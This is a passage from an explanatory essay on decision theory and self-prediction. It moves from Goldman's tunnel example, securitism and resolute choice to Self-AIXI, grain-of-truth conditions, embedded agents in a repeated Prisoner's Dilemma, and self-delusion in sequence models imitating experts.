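In the same 1978 essay, Goldman showed that predicting too much of one's own behaviour can be disastrous. Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. She is in fact going to change lanes, which is illegal, without accelerating. Goldman ranks the four combinations, and we can give them values that fit her ranking:

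| | Doesn't accelerate | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in lane | 10 | 0 (hits the truck) |
| Changes lanes | 3 | 6 |

If Jones takes it as given that she will change lanes, she should accelerate, since changing lanes is worth 6 if she accelerates and 3 if she doesn't. If she takes it as given that she won't accelerate, she should stay in her lane, which is worth 10 rather than 3. If she follows both recommendations, she accelerates in her lane and hits the truck. Goldman concluded that an agent shouldn't hold fixed what it is freely doing at the same moment. Jones has to choose both acts together, and the best combination is to stay in her lane without accelerating, which is worth 10.

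The same reasoning extends to later acts that a present decision would control. Goldman's revised view counts a course of action as an option only if the agent would carry it out if it now wanted to. Douglas Portmore developed this approach into securitism, which holds that an agent ought to take the best course it can secure. A course is "securable" if the agent could now form an intention that, together with permissible attitudes, would lead it to follow that course.

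On this view, whether the professor should accept depends on why he wouldn't write. If he would put the task off whatever he now resolved, writing isn't securable and he should decline. If he wouldn't write because his acceptance would be insincere, but a sincere decision to write would be effective, he should accept and write. The 0.1 is his chance of writing if he accepts in the way he normally would. If a sincere decision would raise that chance to 0.9, accepting with that intention is worth 9, and using 0.1 would lead him to decline by mistake.

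The requirement about attitudes limits what counts as control. In one of Portmore's examples, the only way a man can ensure at 2 pm that he will eat a healthy dinner is by irrationally believing that his life depends on it. Since he has no obligation to believe this, he has no obligation at 2 pm to eat the healthy dinner. In *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Control*, Portmore argues that agents have as much control over beliefs, desires and intentions that respond to reasons as over voluntary acts. An agent therefore shouldn't hold these attitudes fixed when it evaluates an act.

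Securitism still excuses an agent for failings that its present intentions cannot prevent. Travis Timmerman and Jean-Paul Vessel object that securitism can therefore require vicious acts, and Vessel argues for this objection in *Against Securitism, the New Breed of Actualism in Consequentialist Thought* (2015).

Jacob Ross raises a different problem. Sally has an excellent character, but kidnappers will corrupt it. The best she can secure today is that she kills one person five years from now instead of two, but when the day comes, she will be able to avoid killing anyone. Securitism implies that today she has an obligation to kill one person five years from now, and that this obligation disappears when the time arrives. Ross instead requires an agent to do the best it can at every moment, holding fixed only what isn't up to it *at that moment*. For a planner, this means keeping the forecast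 of a later act separate from the recommendation about it. Sally can assume in today's plans that she will kill one person, without endorsing the killing.

Predicting one's own failings may seem evasive. *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) asks whether a person can treat her own likely choices as given and still acknowledge them as exercises of her agency. The paper finds something right in the worry but argues that it does not rule out all use of self-prediction in deliberation. The question concerns choices the agent has yet to face, so it differs from the dispute over predicting the act one is now choosing.

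### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Economists reached the same problem by asking whether people stick to their plans. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who gives future satisfactions less weight the further away they are. Suppose writing a review costs 6 in effort next week and brings satisfaction worth 10 the week after. Let the weights be 1 for the present week, 0.5 for the next and 0.45 for the one after:

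Value today of writing: −6 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.45 = 1.5

Value next week of writing: −6 × 1 + 10 × 0.5 = −1

The agent plans today to write next week, but will then decide not to, although he will have learned nothing new. Strotz proved that someone who weights outcomes by their delay will always confirm his earlier plans only if the weight for a delay of t has the form kᵗ, so that each extra week reduces the weight by the same proportion. With weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64 for delays of zero, one and two weeks, writing is worth 1.6 when he judges it today and 2 when he judges it next week, so he keeps to his plan.

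Decision theorists distinguish three ways of choosing when plans may not survive. A naive chooser assumes it can follow any path and starts on the best one. A sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices and picks the best present act given those predictions, which Strotz called "consistent planning". A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out because it adopted it. In the original example, where declining is worth 5, they do the following:

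| Chooser | Assumption about writing | Choice | Value it expects | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Certain | Accept | 10 | 1 |
| Sophisticated | 10% likely | Decline | 5 | 5 |
| Resolute | Certain, because he planned it | Accept | 10 | 10 |

The naive and resolute choosers make the same calculation, but only the resolute one writes the review, so a professor who wrongly believes he is resolute is a naive chooser.

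Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in a 1990 book and argued that sophistication can be wasteful. According to the summary of its chapter *The feasibility of resolute choice*, a sophisticated chooser will sometimes pay someone else to carry out a plan he could have carried out himself for free. If the professor pays an assistant 1 to make sure he writes, he ends up with 9, while a resolute professor gets 10.

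The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* doubts that resolute choice makes sense as these problems are usually interpreted. If an agent's preference at the time of action takes everything into account, choosing against it to follow a plan seems to contradict the meaning of "preference". If the agent values keeping its commitments, the modeller should include this in the utilities. The entry also notes that resolute choice is not meant for cases in which the agent's attitudes change. It therefore does not help the professor if, like Strotz's planner, he will simply come to prefer not writing. Bermúdez (2010) finds that perspectives conflict, because resolute choice looks compelling from one that cannot guide action.

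The economist Peter Hammond used sophisticated choice to defend expected utility theory. He argued that only an agent that maximises expected utility and updates by conditioning can always plan to follow the path it judges best at the outset. For such an agent, the three approaches agree. But the argument does not cover problems like Parfit's hitchhiker, where even an agent with stable preferences gains from being resolute.

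Experiments differ on which kind of chooser is most common. In *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, most subjects were naive or resolute, slightly more of them naive, and very few were sophisticated. Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, found that most were resolute, a significant minority were sophisticated and few were naive. A modeller therefore can't assume that people predict their later choices correctly.

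### When a commitment is worth buying

An agent that can't rely on its resolve may be able to bind itself. Ulysses knows that if he sails past the sirens unrestrained, he will stay on their island, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. Strotz similarly took his nine-month salary in twelve monthly payments, although this meant giving up interest he could have used.

Suppose the professor can sign a contract that guarantees he will write. If he has a chance p of writing without it, the most he should pay is

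10 − max(5, 10p)

because his alternatives are to decline or to accept without a contract. When p is 0.1, the contract is worth up to 5. When p is 0.8, he would accept anyway, and it is worth only 2. A weaker contract that raised his chance of writing from 0.1 to 0.9 would be worth up to 9 − 5 = 4.

A naive professor would pay nothing for any of these contracts because he expects to write anyway. A calculation that sets his later decision to "write" also wrongly values the contracts at zero, because it gives accepting a value of 10 with or without one.

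Strotz thought that uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities explains why people don't commit themselves more often. Suppose the professor has a 20% chance of falling ill, and writing while ill would make the outcome worth −20. A contract with no exceptions is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4. Declining the invitation is worth 5, so he should decline even if the contract is free. If the contract excuses him when he is ill, and an unwritten review is still worth 0, it is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and he should pay up to 3 for it.

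### Which later decisions the agent may set

In causal terms, the dispute is about which factors in the product formula to strike out. The professor's later decision has the factor P(write | accept) = 0.1. Possibilists strike it out and set the decision to "write", while actualists keep it. The intermediate views set something in the present, such as an intention, and let later decisions follow from it. Let c be whatever else the agent can settle now, and b its later behaviour. The value of a present act a is then

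V(a) = max over c of Σ_b P(b | do(a, c)) × U(a, b, c)

Simple actualism has no c to choose. In securitism, c is a present intention with permissible attitudes. A contract can also be part of c, in which case U includes its price. In possibilism, c includes all the later decisions, so there is nothing left to predict.

Intervening to set a later decision also removes any influence the present act has on it. Timmerman and Philip Swenson describe Andy, who can spend tonight playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer. He will give to charity tomorrow only if he reads tonight, but he finds philosophy tedious, and the best course that includes the games is as good as the best course that includes the reading. Possibilism therefore permits him to play. Setting tomorrow's decision to "give" cuts the causal arrow from reading to giving, and so leaves out the main reason to read.

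A planning program can make the same error when it works backwards from the last step and assumes that the agent will take the best action at every later step. At the professor's second decision, writing is worth 10 and not writing is worth 0, so the program assigns accepting a value of 10. That is correct only if whatever controls the second decision will choose by the same values. If it won't, the program should average the values of the possible later actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each, which requires a self-model.

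One can test whether a later decision belongs in c by varying the present choice and seeing whether the later behaviour changes. Suppose the professor writes 10% of his reviews when he makes no resolution and 12% when he resolves to write. His resolution raises the odds slightly but doesn't determine whether he writes. Accepting with a resolution is worth 1.2, so he should still decline.

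## Building an agent that predicts its own later actions

The professor example assumed a 10% chance that he would write the review. An agent that acts repeatedly can learn such probabilities from its past actions, much as it learns about its surroundings. It can then choose only its next action and use the learned self-model to predict the actions that follow. The theoretical agent Self-AIXI works this way. It is a variant of the older AIXI, which plans all its later actions instead of predicting them.

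### AIXI and Self-AIXI

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as an ideal agent for an unknown world. It considers every environment that a computer program can describe, and gives each a starting weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest description. Simple environments therefore start with more weight, and a description 10 bits shorter makes the weight about 1,000 times larger. This way of assigning weights is a Solomonoff prior, after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. After each percept, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the environments that predicted it best. If ξ(e | h, a) is the weighted average of their predictions, AIXI values a history h at

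V*(h) = maxₐ Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) × [u(e) + V*(hae)]

AIXI takes the maximum again at every later step, so it optimises its whole future policy. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes AIXI as a gold standard to aim for when building practical programs. No computer can run it because, as *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) notes, it sums over infinitely many models and searches all possible sequences of actions. Even in a single known environment with two actions and two percepts, looking ten steps ahead means considering 4¹⁰ sequences, more than a million.

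Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replaced most of this search with self-prediction. Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's mixture of environments and adds a mixture ζ of policies that it might be following. If w(π | h) is the weight of policy π after history h, then

ζ(a | h) = Σ_π w(π | h) × π(a | h)

w(π | ha) = w(π | h) × π(a | h) / ζ(a | h)

The second line is Bayes' rule again. A policy gains weight when it gave a high probability to the action that the agent took. The agent then chooses the action a with the highest value of

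V(h, a; ζ) = Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) × [u(e) + V(hae; ζ)]

where V(h; ζ) is the average of V(h, a; ζ) over the actions, weighted by ζ(a | h). Self-AIXI maximises once, over the present action, and averages over all the later ones. When it imagines an action, it updates the policy weights as it would after a real one, so ζ predicts what the agent would do next *given* that it had acted in that way.

This makes the calculation easier. An agent can estimate the value of a way of behaving by simulating some futures and averaging the results, whereas AIXI must find the best action at every point in every future.

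### Why one-step choice need not be short-sighted

Suppose that each day an agent can take a safe option with a reward of 1 or begin a two-step plan. The first step gives no reward, and the second gives 10 if the agent completes it and 0 if the agent abandons the plan. An agent that counted only its next reward would take the safe option. Self-AIXI also counts the rewards it expects from its later actions. If its self-model gives a 0.9 chance of completing the plan, beginning the plan has an expected reward of 9, so Self-AIXI begins it. It would do the same for any chance above 0.1.

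The self-model can also learn that the agent improves on its habits. The agent's past choices maximised value at the time, so policies that predict such choices gain weight, and ζ comes to predict that the agent will keep making them.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* generalises the rule to an agent that searches over its next k actions and leaves the rest to its self-model. Its agents act forever, so a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight:

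Q₁(h, a) = Σₑ P(e | h, a) × [(1 − γ) × u(e) + γ × V(hae)]

Qₖ(h, a) = Σₑ P(e | h, a) × [(1 − γ) × u(e) + γ × max_b Qₖ₋₁(hae, b)]

V(hae) is the value of letting the self-model choose every action from that point on. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the factor 1 − γ keeps values in the same range. With k = 1 and separate models of self and world, this is Self-AIXI's rule.

The paper argues informally that repeated self-prediction lengthens the effective plan. At first the agent searches k steps ahead and relies on an untrained self-model beyond that. As the self-model learns to predict the results of this search, V comes to represent an agent that searches k steps. Searching k steps and then adding V is now like searching 2k steps. The self-model then learns to predict this longer search, and the effective plan keeps growing.

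Suppose the plan now has four steps, and on some days the agent finds the first few already done. The safe option is still available at the start of each day. With one step left, a one-step planner compares 10 with 1 and completes the plan. Once the self-model has learned this, a plan with two steps left is also worth about 10, so the agent continues from there too. The same then happens with three steps left, and later with all four. The agent works backwards from the end, as in ordinary dynamic programming, but it learns each stage from experience, so it needs experience of the later stages before it can value the earlier ones correctly.

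### The grain-of-truth condition

For this argument to work, the self-model has to become accurate. The usual guarantee relies on a condition called a "grain of truth", a term from the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. A predictor P has a grain of truth if there is a constant C above zero such that, for every finite history h,

P(h) ≥ C × (true probability of h)

A mixture meets this condition if one of its hypotheses is true and has a positive starting weight, which can then serve as C. The mixture's predictions of the whole future converge to the true ones with probability 1, even if the world keeps changing. If this weight is w, the expected loss over all time is at most log₂(1/w) bits, where loss is the number of extra bits the agent would need to record its history because its predictions were imperfect. For a starting weight of one in a million, the limit is about 20 bits.

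The true hypothesis about Self-AIXI's actions is its own policy, which depends on the mixture. If the policy isn't among the hypotheses, adding it changes the mixture, which may change the agent's choices and so its policy. The new policy may also be missing from the hypotheses.

Catt and colleagues reported a proof that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI. The proof assumed that the policy mixture has a grain of truth, but they did not show that any suitable mixture has one. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) credits Cole Wyeth with pointing out that the proof's assumptions were unjustified.

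*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) supplied the missing construction. It uses a "reflective oracle", which answers whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program may consult the same oracle, so it can ask about itself. The oracle avoids contradictions because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. For example, suppose a program asks whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

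Wyeth and colleagues used this device to build a class of policies that contains every computable policy, as well as the best policies for agents whose beliefs range over that class. The class includes a mixture with a grain of truth for all its members. They then constructed from this class a self-predictive agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. A reflective oracle is not computable, but a program can approximate a suitable one ever more closely, although it gives no bound on the remaining error. The construction therefore solves the problem of consistent self-prediction in principle but does not provide a practical algorithm.

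### A false self-prediction that nothing corrects

Even with a grain of truth, the agent can be wrong about what it would do in situations it never enters. Return to the two-step plan, and suppose that the agent cares only about the current day's payoff. Its self-model contains three policies:

| Policy | Starting weight | Chance of beginning the plan | Chance of completing it once begun |
|---|---|---|---|
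| Abstainer | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Quitter | 0.475 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Finisher | 0.025 | 0.01 | 1 |

To value the plan, the agent imagines having begun it. This rules out Abstainer, which never begins. Quitter and Finisher are left in the ratio 0.475 to 0.025, so the chance of completing the plan is

0.025 / (0.475 + 0.025) = 0.05

Beginning is therefore worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The agent takes the safe option, which is worth 1.

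If the agent began the plan, it would complete it, because completing it is worth 10 and abandoning it is worth 0. The true value of beginning is therefore 10, which AIXI would get because it takes the best action at every step. The self-model's 5% estimate is wrong, and the agent loses 9 every day as a result.

More experience doesn't help. Each safe choice is slightly better evidence for Abstainer than for the other two policies, so Abstainer's weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.993 after 500 days, and the self-model predicts almost perfectly that the agent will take the safe option. But Quitter and Finisher predict the safe choice equally well, so the ratio of their weights never changes, and the chance of completing the plan, given that the agent begins it, stays at 5%. The self-model had a grain of truth throughout, because Abstainer describes the agent's behaviour correctly and started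 with half the weight.

The arithmetic is the same as for Professor Procrastinate, who should decline the invitation because his low estimate of the chance that he would write is accurate. The agent here, however, would finish if it began, so it should begin. The formula gives the same answer in both cases because the agent's record contains nothing about the second step.

If the agent found the first step already done on a few days, it would complete the plan, which would correct the error by ruling out Quitter and raising the value of beginning to 10. A modeller can test for this error by starting some trials in the middle of a plan that the agent never begins. Comparing Q₁ with Q₂ also reveals it, since without discounting the plan is worth 0.5 under Q₁ and 10 under Q₂. When Q₂ is much higher than Q₁ for an action that the agent never takes, the self-model may be wrong about what would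 follow.

### The condition that fails

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that k-step planners approach the best policy given their beliefs, but the proof requires assumptions beyond a grain of truth. The model must give every possible history a positive probability, so that each action has a conditional value, and it must meet technical requirements on how it relates to the agent's actual policy. The most demanding assumption, which comes from Catt and colleagues, is that the agent is "sensibly off-policy".

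Let the shortfall G(h) be the best value available after h minus the value of following the self-model from there. The assumption is that from some time on, for some positive α below 1/γ − 1,

expected G after the action that makes it largest ≤ (1 + α) × expected G after the agent's own action

The self-model must not be much worse at predicting the agent's later actions after an unusual action than it is when the agent behaves normally.

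The proof works because the limit on α keeps γ × (1 + α) below 1. Once the self-model predicts the agent's choices accurately, today's expected shortfall is at most this factor times tomorrow's. The same bound applies at every later step, and no shortfall can exceed 1, so looking further ahead pushes the limit on today's shortfall towards zero. With γ = 0.9, for example, α must be below 0.111. If α is 0.1, the factor is 0.99, and looking 500 steps ahead limits the shortfall to 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007.

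The two-step plan violates the assumption. After the first step, the best available value is 10 and the self-model's value is 0.5, a shortfall of 9.5. After the safe option, the shortfall is 0, and no multiple of 0 is as large as 9.5.

Catt and colleagues conjectured that the assumption would hold for all reasonable classes of hypotheses, except perhaps some exotic ones. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproves this for the Solomonoff prior, the standard choice for AIXI. The paper proves that for every fixed k, there is a computable environment and a programming language for measuring description length such that a k-step planner never converges to the best policy given its beliefs. With k = 1 and separate models, this means that Self-AIXI does not always converge to AIXI. The result holds even when the agent has a grain of truth. According to the paper, Wyeth independently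 argued at about the same time that Self-AIXI fails, but without a rigorous proof.

In the published counterexample, the agent can go "up" or "down". The programming language gives very short descriptions to programs that always go up, so they dominate the self-model as long as the agent goes up. The language also favours programs that switch permanently to going up after k downs in a row. A k-step planner can consider going down k times, but its self-model then predicts that it will go up again, so it gives almost no weight to what it could gain by continuing down. Here, as in the two-step plan, a false prediction about an untried situation makes the agent avoid the situation that would correct it. The counterexample shows that this can occur with a prior over all programs, not just with three hand-picked policies. It doesn't show how common the failure is, because the proof uses a programming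 language designed to produce it.

The proof adapts an older result on false beliefs about the world. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) mixes a chosen environment ν with the usual mixture ξ, as (1 − ε) × ν + ε × ξ. When ε is small, the agent starts out almost certain of ν, though every environment keeps some weight. With a suitable ν, even "do nothing" is almost the best policy under the new mixture. Similarly, an agent convinced that any change in its behaviour would be disastrous will never find out otherwise. Both AIXI and Self-AIXI are vulnerable to such false beliefs about the world. Self-AIXI is also vulnerable to false beliefs about itself, which can't affect AIXI because it doesn't use a self-model.

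### Longer searches and exploration

A two-step planner would begin the two-step plan at once, because it assumes it will take the best second action. If the plan had three steps, however, the planner would use its self-model to predict the last one, and a 5% chance of completing the plan would again make it worth 0.5. Any fixed planning depth k leaves some plans out of reach. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that the agent approaches the best policy given its beliefs if k grows without limit and its approximation errors shrink to zero. This result doesn't need the sensibly off-policy assumption, but increasing k gives up much of the computation that self-prediction was meant to save, since the search grows exponentially with k.

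*A Model-Free Universal AI* keeps the one-step rule but has the agent act at random with a small probability ε. It proves that if the agent has a grain of truth, this version of Self-AIXI eventually comes close to optimal, with a margin that depends on ε. In the example, an agent that begins the plan by chance on 1% of days will take 100 days on average to begin it. It will then almost certainly complete the plan and learn that it isn't a quitter. The agent gives up safe payoffs totaling about 1 to correct its self-model this way. As with the five-and-ten problem, exploration is unacceptable when an untried action could be fatal.

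### One model of self and world

Self-AIXI has one mixture over policies and another over environments. It uses its actions to update only the policy weights and its percepts to update only the environment weights, so it learns nothing about its environment from choosing an action.

The "embedded Bayesian agents" of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* have a single mixture ρ over "universes". Each universe λ gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its percepts. When the agent considers an action, it updates the weights of whole universes:

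w(λ | ha) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

The agent then predicts the next percept using the new weights. If the starting weights treat the agent's policy and its environment as independent, the joint model behaves exactly like separate models of the two. Otherwise, an action can be evidence about the environment, including any other agents in it.

The paper's main example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier for the twins. Two identical agents meet every round, but neither knows that the other is a copy. Each gives a probability α to facing a copy of itself and 1 − α to facing an agent whose policy comes independently from the same pool. Each cares only about the current round. Let mₖ be the chance that a policy from the pool defects k times in a row against a defector. After k rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the opponent is a copy is

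α / (α + (1 − α) × mₖ)

and cooperating is better once this exceeds one half. To put numbers on this, suppose that α is 10% and that a policy from the pool defects with probability one half in each of the first five rounds.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Probability of a copy | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.10 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 18% | 1.18 | 1.82 |
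| 2 | 31% | 1.31 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 47% | 1.47 | 1.53 |
| 4 | 64% | 1.64 | 1.36 |

The agents defect in the first four rounds. Each time their moves match, they assign a higher probability to being copies, and from the fifth round on they cooperate. The outcome depends on α. If 3% of the policies in the pool would defect forever against a defector, an agent with α below about 2.9% never cooperates, even though its opponent is a copy.

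The paper defends a high α on grounds of simplicity. A universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity, because a program can describe the agent once and use the description twice. The paper proves that the Solomonoff prior always makes policy and environment dependent on each other, whichever programming language is used to measure program length. The proof doesn't guarantee that α will be high enough for cooperation in a particular game.

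### Why the agents condition

In the repeated game, each universe contains two agents that choose separately, and neither choice causes the other. The choices are linked only through the agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in. A causal theorist would model the action as an intervention, which leaves the weights of the universes unchanged, so defecting is always better by 1, as it was for the twins. Both agents would then defect in every round and receive 1 each, whereas agents that condition on their actions receive 2 each once they start to cooperate.

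One of the paper's two reasons for conditioning is that it allows this kind of cooperation, but cooperating helps the agent only if its beliefs are right. If α is high but the opponent is an independent agent that defects, cooperating earns 0. The other reason, that conditioning fits current AI models, is about convenience. A model that predicts actions and percepts together can supply conditional probabilities without anyone specifying which variables cause which.

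An agent with separate models can also learn to cooperate, but only by adopting a false causal belief. The paper gives such an agent a hypothesis in which the environment copies its move. After enough matching moves, the agent cooperates because it believes its cooperation *causes* the opponent to cooperate. It can behave the same way as the agent with a joint model, so an observer may not be able to tell from their moves which belief each one holds. An experimenter could distinguish the beliefs by randomizing one agent's move, because the other agent would not copy it.

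### Equilibria and untested beliefs

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls the outcome that several such agents settle into a "subjective embedded equilibrium". In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one according to its own joint model, and that model correctly predicts the histories that actually occur. The paper proves that, in repeated games, embedded agents that plan without a limit come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium if their models have a grain of truth and give every history a positive probability.

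The definition leaves beliefs about untried actions open. Suppose that two agents always cooperate and each is certain that they will. The probability of defecting is then zero, and its conditional value has the 0/0 problem described earlier. The paper fills the gap by taking the limit of models that give defection a small probability ε. Many models have the same limit for what actually happens:

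| Model | Both cooperate | Both defect | Only I defect | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other agent matches me | 1 − ε | ε | 0 | 1 |
| The other agent cooperates anyway | 1 − ε | 0 | ε | 3 |

Mutual cooperation is worth 2, so it is an equilibrium under the first model but not the second. As ε goes to zero, both models predict constant cooperation, so a history in which the agents cooperate is not evidence for one model over the other.

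The paper also defines a stricter "embedded equilibrium", in which all agents evaluate untried actions using the same specified account of how their policies are related. For instance, a designer who runs two copies of one program could specify that the copies' policies always match. Mutual cooperation is then also an embedded equilibrium.

The paper proves that in more general environments, where agents must also learn what rewards their actions bring, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. For example, an agent might believe that any action other than the one its policy chooses would bring the lowest possible reward, and so never test that belief. Convergence to a subjective equilibrium therefore doesn't show that an agent is doing well.

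### What a joint model can fail to learn

A joint model needs a grain of truth for the whole universe, including the agent. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) showed how this can fail for an agent they call joint AIXI, which applies the Solomonoff prior to a single sequence of actions and percepts, then plans optimally using the resulting predictions. According to the summary in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the prior covers probability distributions that a program can approximate from below. Joint AIXI's own behaviour is harder to compute than these distributions, so no hypothesis in the prior describes a universe that contains the agent. Wyeth and Hutter showed that joint AIXI fails to learn from certain adversarial sequences of actions and percepts that no program could generate.

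In a joint model, an agent's failure to predict its own actions can also distort its beliefs about the world. Suppose that one universe assigns an average probability of 0.8 to each percept that occurs and 0.5 to each action the agent takes, while another assigns 0.6 to the percepts and 0.9 to the actions. At each step, before rescaling, the first universe's weight is multiplied by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and the second's by 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The second universe comes to outweigh the first, although it predicts percepts less well. A third universe that assigned 0.8 to the percepts and 0.9 to the actions would have its weight multiplied by 0.72 and would overtake both, but the model may not contain such a universe if it has no accurate description of the agent. Separate models avoid this error because actions never change the weights of environments.

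*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* restores the grain of truth in two ways. The first takes the reflective oracles that Wyeth and colleagues used and extends them to whole universes. This allows unlimited planning and lets agents start with different priors, but when a program never produces an output, the oracle may assign the missing probability arbitrarily. The second uses a new oracle that answers questions about the joint model's own predictions. It leaves the missing probability unassigned, but every agent that uses it must share one prior and can plan only a finite number of steps ahead. Neither oracle corrects false beliefs about untried actions, and the paper's proof that planners with a fixed k can fail applies to both.

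## Learning from one's own past actions and present intentions

An agent with a joint model of itself and the world treats its own actions as evidence about the world. This misleads it if the model learned what actions indicate by watching someone better informed. But ignoring its own behaviour can also mislead the agent, because whatever inclines it towards an action may also affect how well that action turns out.

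### Mistaking a guess for an expert's choice

*Shaking the foundations*, a 2021 technical report by Pedro Ortega and colleagues, describes the first error in sequence models. These models, which include language models, predict each item in a sequence from the items before it. A sequence model can learn from recordings of an expert at work, then act by sampling from its predictions of what the expert would do next.

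Suppose there is a prize in either the left or the right box, with equal odds, and a frog in the other. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens that box. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand. When the model has to choose for itself, it gives each box a probability of one half and picks at random. Say it picks the left box:

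Conditioning: P(prize left | left) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

Intervening: P(prize left | do(left)) = 0.5

If the model conditions on its choice, it assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, whichever box it picks. The paper calls this self-delusion. The model's probabilities are correct for an observer who sees the *expert* open a box, because the expert knows where the prize is. But the model picked its own box at random, independently of the prize's location. The do-operator gives the right answer because it removes the factor that describes how an informed expert chooses.

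Opening the box puts an end to this delusion, but when outcomes are noisy it can survive. To use invented numbers, let one of two slot machines pay out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and let the expert choose the better machine 90% of the time. A model that imitates the expert plays the left machine and keeps losing:

| Losses in a row on the left machine | Belief that it is the better one, conditioning | Belief that it is the better one, intervening |
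|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 79% | 30% |
| 2 | 94% | 16% |
| 3 | 98% | 7% |

Each loss on the left machine should multiply the odds that it is the better machine by 3/7. But conditioning on the choice to play it also multiplies those odds by 9, since the expert would be nine times as likely to choose the left machine if it were better. The model therefore becomes more confident in the left machine each time it plays it and loses.

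The paper reports a small simulation of this kind, with a noisy expert and three runs of twenty rounds for each method. With conditioning, the agent settled on the best machine in one run and mostly played inferior ones in the other two, in one case choosing the same inferior machine in nineteen rounds. With intervention, the agent tried several machines in all three runs and ended up mostly playing the best one. These six runs illustrate the mechanism, but they are too few and too short to show how often it does damage.

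### The Bayesian control rule

*Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference* (Ortega and Braun, 2013) gives the general form of the correction. The hidden state s now includes the task the agent faces, and hᵢ is again the history before step i. The symbol ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to 1.

Conditioning on past actions: P(s | h) ∝ P(s) × ∏ P(aᵢ | s, hᵢ) × P(eᵢ | s, hᵢ, aᵢ)

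Intervening on past actions: P*(s | h) ∝ P(s) × ∏ P(eᵢ | s, hᵢ, aᵢ)

The second formula drops the action factors, so the agent learns from the results of its actions but not from the fact that it took them. Ortega and Braun argue for this on the grounds that an agent can be surprised by what it observes but not by what it chose. V_joint, the value of a single intervention on all remaining actions, uses the same update for future actions. The second formula also applies it to past actions.

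The Bayesian control rule then chooses the next action with probability

P(a) = Σₛ P(a | s, h) × P*(s | h)

where P(a | s, h) is the chance that an expert who knew s would take a. An easy way to follow the rule is to draw a hidden state at random from P* and do what the expert would do in that state. After one loss on the left machine, the agent plays it again with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%. If it had conditioned on its first choice, the figure would be 74%.

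This generalises a method that William Thompson proposed in 1933 for comparing two drugs. He suggested giving each drug to a share of patients equal to the current probability that it is the better one, so that a run of bad luck could not permanently rule out a good drug.

The rule doesn't calculate the expected utility of each action, and Ortega and Braun acknowledge that other methods are optimal for simple problems of this type. They argue that maximising expected utility often takes too much computation and requires the designer to choose a complete policy before there is any evidence that the model is sound. Their rule needs a good policy for each possible task and can only mix those policies. Suppose the agent could pay a small fee to look into a box before choosing. An expert who knows where the prize is would never pay, so an agent that follows the rule never pays either, even when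 looking would be worth far more than the fee.

As with any use of the do-operator, the agent also needs to know the causal order. If someone put the prize in whichever box the agent had chosen, the recordings would look the same, but setting the choice to "left" would then guarantee that the prize is on the left.

### When past actions are good evidence

Conditioning is correct when someone better informed took the action, as with an observer watching the expert. It is also harmless when the agent already knows everything that influenced the action. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, state the general condition: if the known facts x include all the direct causes of an action, then

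P(outcome | x, do(a)) = P(outcome | x, a)

They argue that an agent learning from its own experience normally meets this condition, because it knows the causes of its own actions. An athlete deciding whether to shoot knows whether she is injured, so she can learn from her record how often her shots succeed when she is injured and when she is not. A coach who doesn't know about the injury may misread the same record, since injury affects both how often she shoots and how often she scores.

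This argument is compatible with the earlier one that self-delusion is possible, because the two concern different data. Suppose the model in the box example records 1,000 of its own guesses. It will go left about 500 times and find the prize there about 250 times, so conditioning on "left" in this record puts the probability of finding the prize at one half, the same as intervening. The delusion arises when the model applies frequencies from the expert's choices to its own guesses.

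By the same reasoning, an agent that has forgotten why it acted can learn from its past actions. If it saw someone put the prize in the left box, went left and then forgot what it saw, its choice is excellent evidence that the prize is in the left box. Removing the action factor would discard this evidence.

The choice of method also matters less when the percepts reveal the hidden state. For example, a robot that can see which task it faces can learn little more about the task from its own movements.

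### Self-delusion in language models

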